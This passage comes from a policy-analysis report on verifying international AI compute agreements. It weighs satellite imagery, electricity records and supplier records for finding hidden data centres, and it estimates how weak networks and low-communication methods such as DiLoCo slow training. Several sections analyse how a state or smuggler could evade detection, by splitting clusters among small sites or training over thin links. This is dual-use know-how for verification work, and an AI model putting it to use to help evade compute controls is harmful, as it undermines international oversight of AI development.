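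Groups that track AI data centres with satellite images are cautious about what the images can reveal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and describes images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases. It estimates that its own database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty interval of 30 to 79 percent. It also notes that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Those buildings would exceed 10 megawatts, so even a large site's cooling equipment may not be visible.

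Images are much more useful for checking a known site than for finding one. The Federation of American Scientists compared a developer's announcements about a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from that month showed builders still laying the foundations. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus showed 35 gas turbines, although the Federation says permits allowed 15. An inspector could similarly compare a declared number of chips with the cooling equipment outside.

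By these standards, satellites would have a fair chance of spotting the cluster of 16,384 H100s, while the cluster of 1,016 would look like an ordinary commercial building. Blackwell chips with the same capacity as the larger cluster would draw 14 megawatts, and a 40 percent gain in efficiency would reduce that to the 10-megawatt threshold.

### What electricity records add

A training cluster draws a large, steady load day and night, while most offices and shops use far less after closing time. Utility records can therefore be used to identify candidate sites that look unremarkable from above. But smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Investigators need the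 utility's cooperation to get the records, which cover only the power it supplies.

Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international inspectors when clusters exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents, and give it no role at 1,000. They would send inspectors to sites with unusual power demand, even if that meant visiting every aluminium smelter. Visiting a few hundred large sites is feasible, but a list of sites drawing one megawatt would include thousands of ordinary businesses.

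### Whether to track chips or sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to find unauthorised data centres. Scher and Thiergart reply that an agreement should put more weight on tracking the chips, mainly because a state might split a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is too little to give a site away, and they expect that a state that already had the chips could hide clusters of that size.

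They also argue that an agreement would regulate chips rather than buildings. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to uses other than AI, so a rule about buildings would send inspectors into many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch.

The small sites are somewhat easier to find than the 6-megawatt figure suggests, because 5,000 H100s need about 9 to 10 megawatts once the other computing equipment and cooling are included. That is close to the size at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed. Blackwell chips would need only 5 or 6 megawatts for the same computing capacity, so sites using them would be about as hard to find as the original figure suggests. Dividing a cluster also gives inspectors more chances to discover it. If they had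 an independent 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, because one method of hiding might work at all 20 sites, but one discovery might also lead inspectors to the rest.

The case for watching sites is stronger for smuggled chips than Scher and Thiergart's general argument suggests. Tracking chips from the factory misses the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes have already reached China illegally. Authorities can look for those chips only through informants, sales records and the places where they run. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data-centre construction as well as chips.

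### Suppliers' records

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest checking data-centre suppliers' public statements and private documents for signs of hidden sites. They class this as a supplement, along with satellite images and inspections, because a determined state could get around it. They add that evading one check can expose a state to others, since it involves more contractors and staff who might report what they know.

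Supplier records could show what a picture can't. A transformer order normally states the power rating, the customer and the delivery address, and the manufacturer may receive it a year or more before the site opens. Cooling contracts can give the heat load per rack, which distinguishes an AI hall from an ordinary computing hall better than total power does. Maintenance visits show whether a site is still running. An inspector with these records could ask why a company that declares 1,016 H100s, which need about 2 megawatts, has bought power and cooling equipment for 30 megawatts.

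There may be an innocent explanation, such as planned expansion or a factory next door. The records will also leave out second-hand equipment and sales by companies in countries that don't cooperate. For a Chinese site, most of the useful documents would be in China, so this evidence depends heavily on whether the Chinese government wants inspectors to have it.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, authorities would collect sales records from makers of chips, servers and racks, and interview people who build and maintain data centres. The listed companies don't include manufacturers of transformers or chillers. Adding all of them would bring in many irrelevant orders, but liquid-cooling suppliers serve a much narrower market, so their records would be a sensible place to start.

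## How much a weaker network slows training

A buyer who can't get enough switches, adapters or transceivers can still train models, but more slowly. An analyst can estimate the delay by comparing the computing time in one training step with the time it takes to send the results over the network. The delay depends heavily on how engineers divide the work among the chips.

### Which links each method loads

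Much of the traffic comes from all-reduces. In a common version, the n participants form a ring and each divides its data into n pieces. The pieces travel round the ring, and each participant adds its own values as they pass, until each holds the finished sum of one piece. The finished pieces then travel round the ring until everyone has all of them. Each participant sends n − 1 pieces in each half, so it sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the data in total. This multiple is 1.75 for eight participants and 1.98 for 128, and it never exceeds 2.

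This example uses a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), trained on 128 servers with eight H100s each. The model has 80 layers and represents each token (a fragment of text) as 8,192 numbers. Each training step processes 4 million tokens, or 31,250 per server.

Tensor parallelism within a server needs about four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With 16-bit numbers, each one covers 512 MB (31,250 × 8,192 × 2 bytes), so over 80 layers each accelerator sends about 287 GB per step. An H100's NVLink carries that in 0.6 seconds. It would take 1.4 seconds on an H800, whose links NVIDIA slowed for the Chinese market, 4.5 seconds over PCIe on a board without NVSwitch, and 5.7 seconds through a 400 Gb/s adapter. The accelerators can do little else during the transfer, because the next calculation needs the combined result.

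Data parallelism puts much less load on the network. If each server holds a full copy of the model, the servers exchange gradients once per step, about 35 GB per accelerator. Much of this exchange can happen while the accelerators are still computing.

Pipeline parallelism sends even less data. If four servers each hold a quarter of the layers, a server in the middle sends only about 4 GB per step. The main slowdown comes from servers sitting idle while the first piece of work moves through the stages and while the last one finishes. With four stages and 30 pieces of work per step, the servers are idle for about 9 percent of the time.

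| Method | What travels | Sent per accelerator per step | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 accelerators | Partial results within each layer | 287 GB | NVLink |
| Expert, large model described below | Tokens to their experts and back | about 60 GB | NVLink or scale-out network |
| Data, 128 servers | Gradients, once per step | 35 GB | Scale-out network |
| Pipeline, 4 servers | Results at the boundary between stages | 0.5 GB | Scale-out network |

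### Computing time against exchange time

Training a dense model, in which every weight is used for every token, takes about six operations per weight per token. One step of the example therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million = 1.68 × 10¹⁸ operations. If each H100 achieves 400 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), the 1,024 accelerators finish in 4.1 seconds. A rate of 400 teraFLOP/s is about 40 percent of the chip's 16-bit maximum. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that AI companies were achieving at best about 40 percent on trillion-parameter models.

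The gradients take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The common Adam optimizer also keeps about 12 bytes of records per weight, or 840 GB, which is more than the 640 GB of memory in a server. Each server therefore stores the records for only a share of the weights. It receives the summed gradients for that share, updates those weights and sends them to the other servers. Together, the two transfers move as much data as one all-reduce, so splitting the records adds no traffic.

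Each server sends 1.98 × 140 = 278 GB per step. The table shows how long this takes at full rated speed and the share of time the accelerators spend computing.

| Network per server | Exchange | Time computing, no overlap | Time computing, full overlap | Full overlap, 16 million tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 400 Gb/s adapters | 0.7 s | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One 200 Gb/s adapter | 11 s | 27% | 37% | nearly 100% |
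| One 25 Gb/s link | about 90 s | 4% | 5% | 18% |

Overlap means sending the gradients of some layers while the accelerators are still computing those of others. It can hide an exchange that takes less time than the computation, but it helps little when the exchange takes far longer. Even with full overlap, a training run that should take 100 days would take about 270 days with one 200 Gb/s adapter and almost six years with one 25 Gb/s link.

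Larger batches recover more of the lost speed because the accelerators compute for longer before each exchange, while the gradients stay the same size. But extra tokens in a batch eventually add little to the accuracy of the gradient. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for its largest Llama 3 model, so the last column is realistic for some runs. Hiding the exchange over a 25 Gb/s link would require a batch of about 87 million tokens, and much of the computing would probably be wasted.

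Pipelines also help, because a server that holds a quarter of the model has only a quarter of the gradients to exchange. With pipelines of four servers, the exchange over one 200 Gb/s adapter takes 2.7 seconds instead of 11. Even if the exchange did not overlap with computation, the accelerators would then compute for a little over half the time. An analyst who assumed the simplest division of work would badly underestimate how fast this cluster can train.

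For a dense model with a full copy on each server, there is a shortcut that works without knowing the model's size:

exchange time ÷ computing time ≈ 2S / 3WT

S is the speed the server achieves in operations per second, W is its network speed in bytes per second, and T is the number of tokens it handles per step. In the example with eight adapters, the formula gives 0.17. With pipelines of p servers, the analyst divides the result by p.

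The formula also shows why weak networks hurt large clusters most. If 2,048 servers share a batch of 16 million tokens, each gets only about 7,800. Eight 400 Gb/s adapters per server are still enough, because the exchange takes about 0.7 times as long as the computing and can overlap with it. With one 200 Gb/s adapter per server, the exchange takes 11 times as long as the computing. Four-server pipelines reduce that to almost three times.

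Benchmarks on well-connected H100s are consistent with this. Patel and Nishball reported in 2025 that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 16-bit arithmetic used 54.5 percent of the chips' maximum speed on 64 H100s and 53.7 percent on 2,048. With 8-bit arithmetic, the figure fell from 38.1 to 35.5 percent. The faster arithmetic leaves less computing time during which the chips can exchange data without delaying training.

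### DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster

The best-documented large cluster with a weak network is DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2, which the company designed around plug-in cards in 2021. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepSeek put about 10,000 A100 cards into some 1,250 servers. Each server had a single 200 Gb/s InfiniBand adapter, compared with nine in NVIDIA's own A100 server.

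DeepSeek built two separate fat trees, each with 800 ports, and joined them with a small number of links. Its scheduling software let at most one job span both trees, and arranged that job so that only one pair of servers communicated across the links. The network used 122 switches. An and colleagues calculate that a three-layer network for the same number of accelerators in NVIDIA's servers would have needed 1,320. Using relative prices, they calculate that the network made up 3 percent of Fire-Flyer's hardware cost, compared with 17 percent for the NVIDIA design.

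The cards originally had no NVLink, so DeepSeek wrote software called HFReduce to combine gradients on the host processors. Each card copies its gradients into the server's main memory, the processors add up the eight sets, and only the sum crosses the network. In tests on 16 to 1,440 cards, HFReduce combined 6.3 to 8.1 GB of gradients per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB for NVIDIA's standard library. DeepSeek later joined the cards in pairs with NVLink bridges, which raised the speed above 10 GB/s and made tensor parallelism practical within each pair.

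A 200 Gb/s adapter could combine at most about 12.5 GB of data per second, because an all-reduce sends the data almost twice. DeepSeek's best results were 65 to 80 percent of that limit. An analyst should increase the ideal exchange times in the table above by a quarter to a half, and by more if the owner lacks engineers as good as DeepSeek's.

Training scaled well up to several hundred cards. For a dense model with 13 billion parameters, going from 64 to 512 cards cut the time per step from 64.1 seconds to 9.7. An and colleagues call this 91 percent efficiency, but the times they report work out to 82 percent (a 6.6-fold speed-up out of an ideal 8). At 512 cards, each card reached about 131 teraFLOP/s, or 60 percent of its measured speed on simple matrix arithmetic.

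These results are consistent with the poor figures for H100s with one 200 Gb/s adapter. DeepSeek's test used 8.4 million tokens per step on 64 servers, or 131,000 tokens per server, four times as many as in the example. The H100s in the example also compute three times as fast. Together, these differences make communication take about 13 times as long relative to computation in the example. DeepSeek also used four-stage pipelines, which reduced the gradient traffic. A network that suited A100s in 2021 may leave newer chips idle most of the time, so a buyer who smuggles faster accelerators needs a faster network or a different training method to benefit fully.

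Fire-Flyer is weaker evidence for very large runs. The largest language-model test An and colleagues report used 640 of the cluster's 10,000 cards, and DeepSeek designed the cluster when most of its models had fewer than a billion parameters. For its next design, the company planned one network adapter per accelerator.

### Training with rare synchronisation

Accelerators can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and train on different data. After a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500, each group calculates how much its weights have changed. The groups average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and resume training from the updated model.

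Exchanging data every 30 steps instead of after every one cuts the traffic by a factor of 30, and compressing the changes cuts it further. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 30 steps take 123 seconds. Over a 25 Gb/s link, an exchange with four bits per value would take 22 seconds, so the accelerators would spend 85 percent of the time computing. If they exchanged 16-bit gradients after every step, that share would be 4 percent.

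However, the model may learn less from each step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer the groups train alone, the further their copies drift apart and the less useful the average becomes. Training can therefore be inefficient even when a large share of the time is spent computing.

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was an early large test. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training it for 42 days on up to 112 H100s on three continents, linked at 0.5 to 4 Gb/s. Each eight-chip server trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges. The median exchange took 103 seconds among servers in the United States, so the chips computed 96 percent of the time, and 469 seconds worldwide, so they computed 83 percent of the time. Training used 43 percent of the chips' maximum speed without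 any exchange and 36 percent worldwide.

Covenant-72B is about seven times as large. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants for the computing they contributed. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s, took part in each round. They trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, sent only the largest 1.6 percent of the changes to the model, and carried the rest over to later rounds. The exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so the accelerators computed for 94.5 percent of the time.

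That percentage is less impressive than it looks because each B200 ran at less than a quarter of its 16-bit maximum, or about 530 teraFLOP/s based on the number of tokens per round. The fixed 20-minute window may have left faster machines waiting for slower ones.

The reported connection speeds also look too low. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mb/s for sending and 500 Mb/s for receiving, but their compression figures imply that each participant had to send about 2 GB and receive up to 37 GB. Receiving 37 GB at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. The limits may apply to each accelerator rather than each server, in which case a server would need about 4 Gb/s. An ordinary H100 server with eight 400 Gb/s adapters has about 800 times that bandwidth.

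Covenant-72B did about as well as conventionally trained models of its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weak network.

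The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the 10²⁴ limit at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training, but only about 1/45 of Patel and Nishball's estimate for GPT-4.

Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) makes more careful comparisons on smaller models. It pairs models trained with DiLoCo, which synchronises rarely, with matching models trained the ordinary way. At 9 billion parameters, the DiLoCo version averaged 68.0 on text tests against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 against 56.2 on image tests. Quality was maintained with two to eight groups and fell slightly with 16. Four-bit compression did almost no harm, but two-bit compression raised the model's error by 32 percent. Lidin and colleagues used two bits successfully, but their method keeps track of what each round leaves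 out.

The same researchers simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. To keep the accelerators computing 90 percent of the time, ordinary training needed 183 Gb/s, and DiLoCo with four-bit compression needed 0.75 Gb/s. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections that *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) puts at 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training ran at about the speed of a single site and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same connections. The researchers call the comparison with ordinary training somewhat contrived, because a serious attempt at ordinary training would have reserved more bandwidth.

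Synchronising less often reduces the traffic between groups but not within them. Each group must hold the whole model, and one the size of GPT-4 needs at least 135 H100s, or 17 servers connected by a good network. A buyer with no switches is limited to models that fit in one server. The published tests used no more than about 20 groups, so they don't show that 128 or 2,048 separate servers could train one model well.

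### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Mixture-of-experts models, which need expert parallelism, have far more weights than they use on any one token. This reduces computation more than network traffic, because the gradients still cover all the weights and tokens must be sent to their experts and back in every layer.

Suppose a model uses 37 billion parameters per token, has 60 layers and sends each token to experts on four other servers. Each copy of a token is 16 KB, so sending copies to the experts and back in every layer, on both the forward and backward passes, moves about 16 MB per token. A server with 31,250 tokens sends about 490 GB per step. The computation takes 2.2 seconds. Eight 400 Gb/s adapters carry the data in 1.2 seconds, while a single 200 Gb/s adapter takes 20 seconds.

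Larger batches don't help here, because every extra token adds more traffic. Engineers can reduce that traffic by keeping tokens near their experts or sending numbers at lower precision, and a 72-accelerator rack can keep most of the traffic on NVLink.

DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster lost efficiency even at a modest size. A 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model ran at 93 percent efficiency on 320 cards but 76 percent on 640, relative to 40 cards. Patel and Nishball found that one cloud company's older H100 service was 10 percent slower than average on a 70-billion-parameter dense model and 15 to 20 percent slower on a mixture-of-experts model, though they don't give the cause. DiLoCo has matched ordinary training on mixture-of-experts models, but only small ones that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

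Reinforcement learning puts less load on the network. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The machines that generate attempts receive new weights from time to time and send back text, without exchanging gradients, and they can work for a while with slightly old weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model on machines around the world. The model's weights take up 64 GB, which a 1 Gb/s connection carries in under nine minutes, while an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB.

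The machines that update the weights still need a good network between them. Reinforcement learning also starts from an already trained model, although a buyer could use a published one.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting bandwidth by putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough outside bandwidth for text. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens per second, a group would need about 4 Mb/s. At that speed, a Covenant-72B participant would take more than an hour to send its changes and 21 hours to receive everyone else's, and new weights for INTELLECT-2 would take a day and a half to arrive. A limit close to what text needs would still obstruct both training methods, but a limit of several gigabits per second would not.

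### Failures and useful running time

In ordinary training, one broken link can stop the whole job. Patel and Nishball assume that each link between an accelerator and its switch fails once in five years on average. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, some link then fails every 26 minutes.

After a failure, the cluster restarts from its last saved copy of the model. If the restart takes ten minutes and the cluster has to repeat five minutes of work, the losses grow with the number of links:

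| Accelerators, one link each | Average time between link failures | Running time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 43 hours | 0.6% |
| 16,384 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 9% |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 57% |

Better software reduces the work lost after a failure. A replacement server can copy the current weights from the memory of a working one. Patel and Nishball calculate that this cuts the loss in a 100,000-accelerator cluster from as much as 229 accelerator-days per failure to about four. Most leading AI companies already did this in 2024, but many smaller firms still restarted from saved copies.

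A thin network has fewer links that can fail. With one adapter per server, 16,384 accelerators need only 2,048 links to their switches, and at the same failure rate, one link would fail about every 21 hours. Copper cables also fail less often than optical links. But a buyer who relies on used transceivers or has few spares could see much higher failure rates.

Other parts of a cluster fail as well as its links. An and colleagues report that network link failures made up 30 percent of hardware faults on Fire-Flyer, excluding NVLink errors, which made up 43 percent of the accelerators' error messages. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Faulty switches and cables caused about 8 percent of them. Meta still kept the cluster training more than 90 percent of the time.

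Synchronising rarely can limit the effect of failures as well as reduce traffic. In the Google DeepMind system, when one group of chips fails, the others keep training and the failed group catches up later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 150,000 chips that each fail once a year, a much higher rate than Meta's. Ordinary training did useful work 72 percent of the time, or 88 percent if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 98 percent. With 1.2 million chips, the figures were 27, 58 and 88 percent respectively.

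Losing servers is more disruptive in small runs with few groups. When INTELLECT-1 lost four of its 12 servers at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.
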